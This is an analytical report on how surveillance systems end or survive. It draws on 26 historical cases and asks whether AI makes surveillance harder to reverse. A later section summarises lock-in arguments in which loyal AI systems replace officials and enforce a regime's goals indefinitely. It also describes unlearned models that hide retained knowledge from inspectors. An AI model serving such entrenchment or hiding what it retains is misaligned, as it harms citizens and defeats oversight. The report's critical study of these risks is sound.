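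San Francisco's ban on face recognition was still in force five years later, but some officers had tried to get around it. The Washington Post found in 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which had also restricted the technology, officers had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times. These numbers are very small for large police forces, so the bans seem to have prevented most use. Cities could close the loophole by forbidding officers to ask other agencies for help.

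New Orleans went further in loosening its ban. The council had prohibited face recognition and predictive policing in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising and the police short of officers, it allowed face recognition searches in investigations of violent crimes. Politico later examined the first 15 searches police completed under the new rules. Nine found no match, and three of the other six identified the wrong person. Fifteen searches are too few to measure the software's accuracy, but they provide little support for the claim that the ban had kept murderers free.

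The council's rules did not allow live monitoring of the streets. But in May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private non-profit, Project NOLA, had been scanning faces through more than 200 cameras in the city for two years and sending alerts to officers' phones when it spotted someone on a watch list. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April. Because the police did not own the cameras or run the software, they could more easily receive the results without following the council's procedure.

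### France's Olympic trial

A French law of May 2023 allowed the authorities to try connecting software to street cameras and drones at sports, cultural and other large events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software looked for eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, crowd surges, dangerous crowding, people who had fallen, people entering a closed area, and people or vehicles going the wrong way. It alerted an operator, who decided what to do. The law prohibited face recognition and set the trial to end on 31 March 2025.

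Officials argued that no control room can watch thousands of screens at once. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, replied that the Olympics were a pretext for normalizing the technology, and that a camera able to detect a fall could later detect begging or a protest. Both points are plausible, since a software change can adapt the same equipment to either purpose.

An official committee evaluated the trial after the Games and found that the results varied widely. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but much worse at finding abandoned luggage. In the national railway company's stations, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62 per cent were false alarms and only 21 alerts were useful to staff. It was also poor at detecting fires and falls.

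The French government sought an extension anyway. Parliament added one lasting until March 2027 to a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The judges did not decide whether the surveillance was acceptable. The trial's legal basis had expired on 31 March, so it no longer allowed the authorities to use the software.

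Parliament revived the trial in 2026 through a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The law allows the trial until 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games begin. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places, but it does not prevent the trial because the software is not supposed to identify anyone.

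## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the 26 systems in the table below, 13 came back in some form or passed at least part of their work to a successor. France, for example, let its camera trial lapse in 2025 and revived it in 2026. Ten systems ended without a known successor. Of the other three, one continued on a smaller scale, one is still collecting data and one closed only weeks ago. In the table, "moved" means that another body or programme took over that part of the system, and "none" in the middle columns means that the system never had that part.

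| System | Authority | Staff | Equipment | Data | Tools | Immediate cause | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi | Ended | Ended | Ended | Partly ended | Partly ended | Protests and occupations | None |
| KGB | Moved | Moved | Unknown | Moved | Unknown | Failed coup | FSB |
| South Korea's military command | Moved | Moved | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Martial law of 2024 | Three new bodies |
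| Bangladesh's NTMC | Moved | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fall of Hasina | CIS |
| US Army files | Ended | Survived | Unknown | Partly ended | Unknown | Pyle's article, Senate hearings | None known |
| FBI domestic intelligence | Partly ended | Partly ended | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Senate inquiry, Levi's guidelines | Same agency, fewer cases |
| SHAMROCK | Ended | Survived | Ended | Unknown | Unknown | Low value, fear of exposure | None known |
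| MINARET | Ended | Survived | Survived | Unknown | Unknown | Court cases, attorney general's order | None known |
| Total Information Awareness | Moved | Moved | None | None | Moved | Congress cut its funding | Basketball, Topsail |
| NSA bulk phone records | Ended | Survived | Ended | Survived, locked | Moved | Leak, court ruling, expiry date | Narrower programme |
| Its replacement | Ended | Survived | Ended | Ended | Survived | Errors, low value | None known |
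| NSA bulk email data | Moved | Survived | Unknown | Ended | Moved | Internal review, senators' questions | Other NSA collection |
| DEA call logs | Survived | Survived | Unknown | Ended | Unknown | Reaction to the NSA leak | Subpoenas listing many numbers |
| Section 702 | Lapsed, but in force to March 2027 | Survived | Survived | Survived | Survived | Failed renewal votes | Still collecting |
| UK identity register | Ended | Survived | Ended | Ended | Ended | Change of government | None |
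| UK DNA of unconvicted people | Partly ended | Survived | Survived | Partly ended | Survived | European court ruling | None |
| EU data retention directive | Moved | Survived | Survived | Partly ended | Unknown | EU court ruling | National laws in most countries |
| China's travel card | Ended | Unknown | Survived | Unknown | Unknown | End of zero-Covid | None known |
| China's health codes | Partly ended | Unknown | Partly ended | Partly ended | Partly ended | End of zero-Covid | City service codes in some places |
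| TraceTogether | Ended | Unknown | Ended | Ended, except one case | Ended | End of controls, duty to delete | None known |
| Chicago's risk scores | Survived | Survived | None | Survived | Ended | Grants ran out | None known |
| LASER and PredPol | Survived | Survived | None | Survived | Ended | Critical report, budget | Other data-based patrols |
| San Diego cameras, 2020 | Unknown | Survived | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Residents' campaign | New network in 2023 |
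| San Diego cameras, 2026 | Ended | Survived | Partly ended | Partly ended | Ended | Council vote | Too early to say |
| Facebook's face templates | Survived | Unknown | Survived | Ended | Survived | Lawsuits, public concern | New face data for other uses |
| French camera trial | Ended, then revived | Unknown | Survived | Unknown | Unknown | Expiry date, court ruling | Same trial, revived |

No system is known to have lost all five parts. East Germany is the only known case in which the entire staff lost their jobs. Elsewhere, officials and legislators more often withdrew a legal authority or erased data, but left the agency in place.

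### Exposure, usefulness and cost

Public exposure came before most of these endings but was not always necessary. SHAMROCK and the NSA's email programme both ended in secret, though the NSA had reason to worry about exposure of SHAMROCK and about two senators' questions on the email programme. Exposure was also not enough by itself, since AT&T's Hemisphere service and GCHQ's bulk interception both survived it.

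Comparing the NSA's phone-records programme with Section 702 suggests that usefulness matters more than exposure or an expiring law. Snowden exposed both, and both depended on laws with expiry dates, but Congress banned only the phone-records programme, which the oversight board had found nearly useless. However, the phone records were also mostly Americans' own, while Section 702's official targets are foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. Congress may have treated the two differently for either reason, or both.

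Governments sometimes keep surveillance systems despite limited evidence that they work. Many European governments kept data retention laws, and France revived its camera trial. Governments can also end useful systems, as Singapore did with TraceTogether once it stopped trying to contain the virus.

Cost was rarely the deciding factor. Officials cited it when they dropped PredPol and when they cancelled Britain's second identity scheme, but by then both had strong opponents. Citing cost lets officials close a programme without admitting that its critics were right, so there is reason to treat the explanation with some caution. Chicago's risk scores are the case where cost was most plausibly decisive.

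### Expiry dates and emergency powers

Expiry dates in law contributed to four of the endings: the NSA's two phone programmes, Section 702 and the French trial. They don't always lead to an ending. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring Patriot Act sections permanent, according to FAS's *A Legal Analysis of the Reauthorized Patriot Act (CRS)*. Section 215 was one of the two that kept an expiry date.

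Researchers disagree about how often expiry dates work, partly because they study different laws. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, examined temporary laws passed by Israel's parliament and found that most did expire. His study covered temporary legislation in general, so the finding may not apply to surveillance laws, which legislators may renew for fear of being blamed for a terrorist attack.

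Security laws have a worse record. In Britain, PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) describes a committee that spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of restrictions on terrorism suspects. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing an earlier version of those powers. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* adds that ministers often gave Parliament too little information to judge whether the powers worked. Still, in 2010 the House of Lords came within eight votes of rejecting a renewal.

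Australia twice renewed a detention power that its intelligence agency had never used. A 2003 law let the agency seek a warrant to detain someone for up to seven days for questioning. When the law was due to expire after three years, a parliamentary committee recommended renewing it for five years, but parliament renewed it for ten. In 2012 an independent reviewer found no scenario, real or hypothetical, that required detention, but parliament extended the power again in 2014 (Blackbourn and McGarrity, *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, 2016). Few Australian anti-terrorism laws get even this much review. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams counted only two federal ones with an expiry date (*Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, 2013).

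These British and Australian powers concern individual suspects, not mass surveillance, but legislators who vote on them face similar incentives. Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that expiry dates make matters worse by persuading doubtful legislators to pass harsh laws, which later legislators then renew.

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three survey experiments with Jewish Israelis that tested both halves of this argument. The researchers asked whether the security service should be allowed to use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects. In the first experiment, with 1,206 people, 59.2 per cent approved the policy when it was presented as new, but 74.8 per cent would extend it when told that it was already in force. Support for extending it did not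 differ significantly whether the policy had existed for six months or five years, and respondents were not told that it worked.

The experiments support Berman's point about renewal better than her point that an expiry date makes a law easier to pass. People in the first experiment were not significantly more likely to approve a new policy for a limited time than permanently. In the second, about 11 per cent of those who had rejected the permanent version accepted a six-month one, but that was only about ten people. When the third offered all the options side by side, 43.8 per cent chose a temporary policy, 17.5 per cent a permanent one and 38.7 per cent neither. The participants were ordinary citizens rather than legislators, who answer to voters and hear from intelligence officials.

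Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, is more optimistic and cites the repeated renewals of Section 702 as evidence that expiry dates improve debate. Congress did add restrictions in 2018 and 2024. But a deadline can rush legislators. In March 2020, according to EFF, the House passed a renewal of Section 215 without committee consideration or floor amendments.

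In the case studies that Motsenok and colleagues summarise, security laws that lapsed often did so because of politics outside the review rather than the review itself. The American lapses fit this finding. The 2015 lapse followed Snowden's leak and a court ruling, the 2020 lapse resulted from a dispute mostly about other parts of FISA, and the 2026 lapse resulted from the appointment of Bill Pulte. An expiry date makes it easier for opponents of a law to win, but the opposition has to come from something else.

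American states have tried expiry dates for whole agencies since the 1970s. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first reviews removed agencies of little value, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive. The institute favours such laws, so it had no obvious reason to play down their success.

Formal states of emergency can also outlast their deadlines. France declared one after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it five times and in 2017 wrote many of its powers into ordinary law, according to TNI's *When a Temporary State of Emergency becomes Permanent*. In 2022 Liberties, a European campaign network, found that many of its member groups were reporting that governments had kept Covid powers after the crisis. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* attributes this to an "exit problem", in which constitutions specify who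 may declare an emergency and how, but include too little about how it must end. Singapore was an exception because it had a duty to delete its contact-tracing data, although a minister would decide when.

### Courts, legislatures and new governments

Britain's coalition government needed only its majority in Parliament to end the identity register, because no organisation depended on the register. Deleting DNA profiles that the police used every day also required a European court ruling.

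When people who depend on a system want to keep it, somebody has to overrule them. In a democracy that is often a court or legislature, but it was protesters in East Germany and an attorney general in the case of MINARET. A court ruling achieves little if the government ignores it. Russia expanded its surveillance a year after losing the Zakharov case.

Lewis measured how changes of government affect the survival of American federal agencies. An agency's risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled both the presidency and Congress when the agency began and the other party later controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

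An agency's risk of being ended also more than doubled in wartime, because presidents rearranged agencies to mobilise the country. A crisis can therefore end many agencies while the state grows. Yeltsin's repeated reorganisations of the KGB likewise changed its names and structure more than the work it did.

A change of government is neither necessary nor sufficient for dismantling a surveillance system. The US Army cut back its files under Nixon, and Singapore's ruling party closed its own system. Bangladesh has had two new governments since Hasina fell, but the surveillance equipment she left behind is probably still in place.

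### Who holds the records and who can take over the work

The Stasi and the KGB were both secret police forces of collapsing communist states, but only the Stasi lost control of its offices and files to outsiders. That loss is probably a major reason the Stasi closed so completely, although German reunification also removed the state that might have rebuilt it.

Control by outsiders helps only if they oppose the surveillance. American phone companies also held records outside government control, but AT&T searched them for the police in return for payment. In the other cases where no new system replaced the old one, outsiders rarely controlled the records, so their control helps but isn't necessary.

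The effect of a closure depends heavily on whether the same work can continue, either at another agency or under another legal authority. ARDA could take over TIA's software, and the NSA could analyse email data under other authorities. By contrast, no other British agency could simply keep DNA profiles that the police had to delete. Opponents who want a closure to last therefore need to check what else the law allows.

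Seven of the eight conditions are each missing from at least one of the ten endings without a known successor, so none of those seven is necessary. The eighth, the absence of a successor, is present in all ten only because it defines the group. It does seem necessary that the people using a system either stop needing it much or lose the power to keep it. This is close to a truism, but it helps distinguish TraceTogether from the DEA's call logs. Singapore no longer needed to trace contacts, whereas American drug agents still wanted phone records and had a legal way to get them.

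### Why nobody can calculate a rate of reversal

Ten of the 26 systems, or 38 per cent, ended without a known successor. This figure can't be taken as the share for all surveillance systems, because the cases are mostly systems that somebody tried to close, and programmes that remain secret can't be included. Adding 26 hypothetical secret programmes would lower the share to 19 per cent if all were still running, or raise it to 69 per cent if all had closed without successors. Secrecy protects a programme from opponents but also deprives it of public defenders, so it is hard to know whether including the missing cases would raise or lower the share.

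The result also depends on what counts as one system and when the count is made. Counting each of the 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock as a separate ending without a successor would raise the share to 93 per cent. San Diego's first camera network would have counted as an ending without a successor in 2022, but the council approved a new network the next year.

Lewis could estimate risks for federal agencies because a government manual lists them with their start and end dates. His method also allowed for the 175 agencies that still existed when his data stopped in 1997. Nobody has a comparable list of surveillance programmes. Even emergency powers are hard to count, because the International Law Association found in a review of the past three decades that governments use them with or without formally declaring an emergency.

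### Whether surveillance only moves

Half the systems in the table had at least a partial successor, which is good evidence that surveillance often moves elsewhere when a system ends. But a successor can be much smaller, as the NSA's second phone programme was, and it can end too. Auditors also found no sign that the FBI had simply relabelled its domestic intelligence work in the 1970s.

Moving surveillance elsewhere can still leave people with less protection than before. The NSA's alternative to its email programme had less court supervision, and work on TIA's analysis tools continued without the privacy research.

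It is harder to say whether total surveillance has grown or shrunk, because the answer depends on the starting point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing Surveillance Laws in An Era of Sunset Provisions* describes this problem in the debate over the law that created Section 702. That law was a large expansion compared with the 1978 law, which required individual court orders, but a much smaller change from the temporary law of 2007. Total surveillance may well have grown since the 1970s, but that would not mean SHAMROCK survived.

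### How strict the definition should be

None of the 26 systems lost all five parts, so the definition of "dismantled" may be too strict. TraceTogether falls short partly because the police kept data from one murder case, and the Stasi's system partly because its files were kept for victims who wanted to read them. Neither set of records lets anyone resume the surveillance. But under a looser definition, governments could call a system dismantled while keeping the parts that matter most.

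A more practical test is what it would take to restart each system. The attorney general who stopped MINARET could have restarted it with another order, at least until Congress passed FISA in 1978. San Diego would need a council vote, a supplier and new cameras, and Britain would need a new identity register.

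## Whether AI makes surveillance harder to reverse

AI probably makes mass surveillance harder to reverse, because it replaces many of the people who could expose a system or refuse to run it, and it makes old records easier to use. The case that AI could make surveillance irreversible is much weaker. Most of the 26 systems compared above used little or no AI, so the comparison can't settle either question.

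### The argument for lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote an early version of the argument for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In his Econlib summary, *What the Future Holds*, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell within 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China both became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks the weak point is succession. A regime that isolates its future leaders from the outside world falls behind its rivals, but future leaders who are exposed to it may stop believing in the system. He therefore fears technology that solves the succession problem, and a world government, which would have no rivals. In a 2008 Econlib post, he put the chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years or more at 5 per cent.

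*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI might end a dictator's dependence on soldiers and officials, who can desert him. Loyal AI systems could do their work, and surveillance software could search vast amounts of data for dissenters. The regime could also save a copy of a model that had proved loyal and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so it would not have to rely on a new generation of people staying loyal.

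Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most far-reaching claim in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), which considers AI that can do all the mental work people do. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed statement of a regime's goals without loss, and AI systems could interpret and enforce those goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They argue only that this would be technically feasible. It would also require AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers choose, and an institution strong enough to defeat every rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is no widely accepted way to meet the first requirement.

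Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky used the idea to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates that the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than 5 per cent. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a regime that lasted a thousand years and then ended would not be perpetual.

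Surveillance can also become much harder to reverse without becoming irreversible. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year. It will last 20 years on average, and it has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving for 50. If AI cuts the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the average rises to 100 years and the chance of surviving for 50 rises to 61 per cent. But the chance of surviving for 500 years is still below 1 per cent. To have a real chance of lasting forever, the system would need a yearly chance of ending that was zero or kept shrinking towards zero. The difference between long-lasting and permanent surveillance matters for the far future, but people could spend their whole lives under either.

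### Fewer insiders, more useful records

Several past reversals depended on insiders, such as Pyle in the US Army, Snowden at the NSA and the guards who let the citizens' committees into the Stasi's headquarters. If software does most of the surveillance, fewer people can expose a system or let its opponents in. However, each member of a smaller staff may have wider access, so one leaker could reveal more.

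AI could also help a government find organisers before a protest grows, for example by identifying a person many new activists have started to call. This might have made the occupations of December 1989 harder to arrange. But the Stasi already had informers in the opposition and still collapsed, since early warning helps only a government that is willing and able to act on it.

AI's effect on stored data may matter more. A recording that nobody has time to hear is fairly harmless until software can search it. Similarly, the telegrams the NSA copied became more revealing once they came on magnetic tape. In a court brief supporting the AI company Anthropic, the ACLU and the digital rights group CDT (2026) warned about applying AI to the immense datasets that US agencies already hold, and argued that existing law does not protect people from this. If they are right, a government can expand surveillance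 considerably without collecting anything new, and deleting old data is a stronger safeguard than promising not to use it.

Software is also easy to copy. Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI published in 2022, fits on a memory stick, while the Stasi's files fill kilometres of shelves. Anyone who has downloaded Whisper can keep using it, whatever a court or OpenAI later decides.

These effects don't require the human-level AI that Finnveden and his co-authors discuss. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that face recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing have already given states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

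### The price of listening to every call

A rough calculation shows how much cheaper analysis has become. If the 50 million people in a country each spent ten minutes a day on the phone to one another, they would produce 250 million minutes of conversation a day, since each call occupies two people. That is about 1.52 billion hours a year.

In 2025 the chip company Groq charged $0.04 to transcribe an hour of speech with a fast version of Whisper. OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens (pieces of words) to read text with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that could sort the transcripts by topic or flag those that mention a protest. An hour of conversation, with instructions for sorting it, might come to 20,000 tokens. A typist doing the work by hand might need four hours for each hour of speech, work 1,800 hours a year and earn $20,000.

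| Method | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription by machine | 1.52 billion hours × $0.04 | $61 million |
| Classification by machine | 1.52 billion hours × 20,000 tokens × $0.10 per million | $3 million |
| Both by hand | 1.52 billion hours × 4 ÷ 1,800 = 3.4 million people, at $20,000 each | $68 billion |

The machines would cost about $1.28 per inhabitant, roughly a thousandth of what the typists would cost. The typists would outnumber the Stasi's entire staff by 37 to one. Even at the $0.36 an hour that OpenAI itself charged for Whisper, the machines would cost about $550 million, still less than a hundredth of the typists' wages.

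The estimate leaves out the cost of intercepting and storing the calls, acting on the results, and dealing with mistakes. If the average call lasts three minutes, people make about 83 million calls a day. Software that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 83,000 false alarms daily, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 1,400 full-time staff. So the system would still need people who could leak or refuse, but they could all work in one large office building.

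The Los Angeles police gave up PredPol because of its cost, but cost would rarely be a good reason to close a system this cheap. The low price also makes it easier to start again. A government would need years to replace 3.4 million dismissed typists, but it could sign a new software contract the week after cancelling the old one.

### What studies of autocracies have found

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, compared almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest in a database built from news reports. It found that local authorities bought more face recognition technology after unrest in their area.

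The economists tested whether the purchases worked by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition technology than in places that had not. The companies also gained, producing about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a government contract. This gives them a reason to want the surveillance to continue.

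The weather comparison can't fully separate the software's effect from that of other things that places that buy a lot of it may have, such as more police. It also measures unrest, and fewer protests don't necessarily make a government more likely to last.

*The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) reports that 37 of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. Those that survived had used more digital repression on average, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. But rich, well-organised regimes are likely both to last longer and to buy better technology, so the comparison does not show how much the technology helped them survive. Most of the period also came before modern AI.

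In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) found that as police in Chinese counties acquired a national digital surveillance system, arrests of political activists rose and spending on public services fell. This suggests that digital surveillance might help a government by letting it identify its opponents, so that it has less need to keep the whole population reasonably content.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems across ten stages, from the original idea to the system's current state, including Flock's plate readers in the United States, police vans with live face recognition in Britain, and a Chinese platform that combines surveillance data. The researchers expected the features that enable repression to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found the same ones in both, in different combinations. These features included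 administrative data that police could use for other purposes, and human checks that staff did not carry out properly. Six cases are too few to show how common such problems are. One of the six, a tool for checking welfare applications in Amsterdam, is also an example of reversal, since the city abandoned it after a disappointing trial in 2023.

Two earlier cases show that protesters can still defeat a state with extensive surveillance. China's government gave up its zero-Covid policy after protests despite its vast camera network, and protesters in Bangladesh forced out Sheikh Hasina despite her government's spending on interception. Much of the surveillance equipment in both countries remained afterward, which suggests that AI may do more to keep surveillance in place than to keep the people who run it in power.

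### Chips, power and errors

AI surveillance depends on things that a paper archive doesn't need. Data centres use a lot of electricity and have known addresses, so a new government could shut one down quickly. Chips wear out, and models become outdated as people adopt new slang or switch to encrypted apps. Those apps would also hide people's calls from a system that monitors calls, unless the state hacked their phones.

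These weaknesses affect the most ambitious systems most. If one chip can transcribe 200 hours of speech in an hour, about 870 chips running day and night could handle every call in the imaginary country. A government could stockpile that many, or smuggle them in if other states refused to sell. An AI bureaucracy that ran a whole state would need far more computing power, which would be much easier to cut off.

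A single decision can shut down a central system, but someone opposed to the surveillance has to have the power to make it. Sania and colleagues found that central systems run by security agencies and the military often escape formal oversight. Fragmented systems spread responsibility among so many suppliers and users that nobody has to answer for the whole, which helps the systems become entrenched. Flock's network is partly fragmented in this way. Each city that dropped it had to decide separately, and most of Flock's police customers have stayed.

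Errors in AI surveillance help its opponents when courts and voters can act on them. False matches gave American cities a reason to ban face recognition, and poor results weakened the case for the French camera trial. An autocrat may care less about errors, because people who know that the software sometimes flags the innocent may avoid anything that could look like dissent.

### When a supplier refuses

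AI companies can also refuse to let a government use their products for surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in a dispute with the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

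Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, argued that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal and that the department would never engage in it, according to the news site Zeale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed about how much the law prohibits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and argued that AI can combine such scattered data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". The NSA has confirmed that it buys some internet records, so a promise to obey the law would still allow much of what Amodei feared. However, the dispute was about what the contract should allow, not about a known surveillance programme.

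Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting in February that its concerns were understandable, but that many other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

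The courts have split over the designations. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down during a military operation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

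The restriction was never strong, whatever the courts decide. Lin found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude. A supplier in that position may never learn that a customer has broken a contract. Anthropic's refusal could delay a government, but not stop one that had other suppliers. The department needed time to replace Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

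Microsoft had more control over a customer because it ran the computers. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. But The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article, so ending Microsoft's part in the surveillance did not delete them.

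### Deleting what a model has learned

When an agency trains a model on surveillance data, deleting the data doesn't remove everything the agency gained from it. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model, called weights, and erasing the original files doesn't change them. A model trained on a million people's faces also becomes better at recognising the faces of people who were never in the collection. A model may also retain particular records. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered more than 600 passages that the language model GPT-2 had memorised, some with people's names and phone numbers.

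The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered some companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and in 2021 the FTC made it delete the resulting models and algorithms. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to do the same and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after its software wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. These orders are useful precedents, but the FTC regulates businesses and can't order the NSA or a police force to delete models. A law that closed a government system would have to mention the models explicitly.

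An agency can easily delete a whole model if it knows where all the copies are. Removing one person's data while keeping the model is harder. The reliable way is to retrain the model without that data, which can be expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the data into portions, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. With 20 portions, removing one person means retraining one model out of 20. But if a court orders the deletion of a quarter of all records, as happened in effect with Britain's DNA profiles, those records will probably be spread across every portion, and the agency will have to retrain all 20 models.

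Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers, but this may only hide the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested language models treated this way. Where the method was also designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 per cent after the models were compressed by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to save memory. An inspector who tested a treated model only by asking it questions could easily conclude that it had forgotten far more than it had.

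When an agency has trained a model on surveillance data, the safest course is to delete every copy of the model along with the data. If the agency used a general model that anyone can download, such as Whisper, deleting it achieves little because the agency could replace it within an hour. Destroying the recordings matters much more, because the agency could not record last year's calls again.
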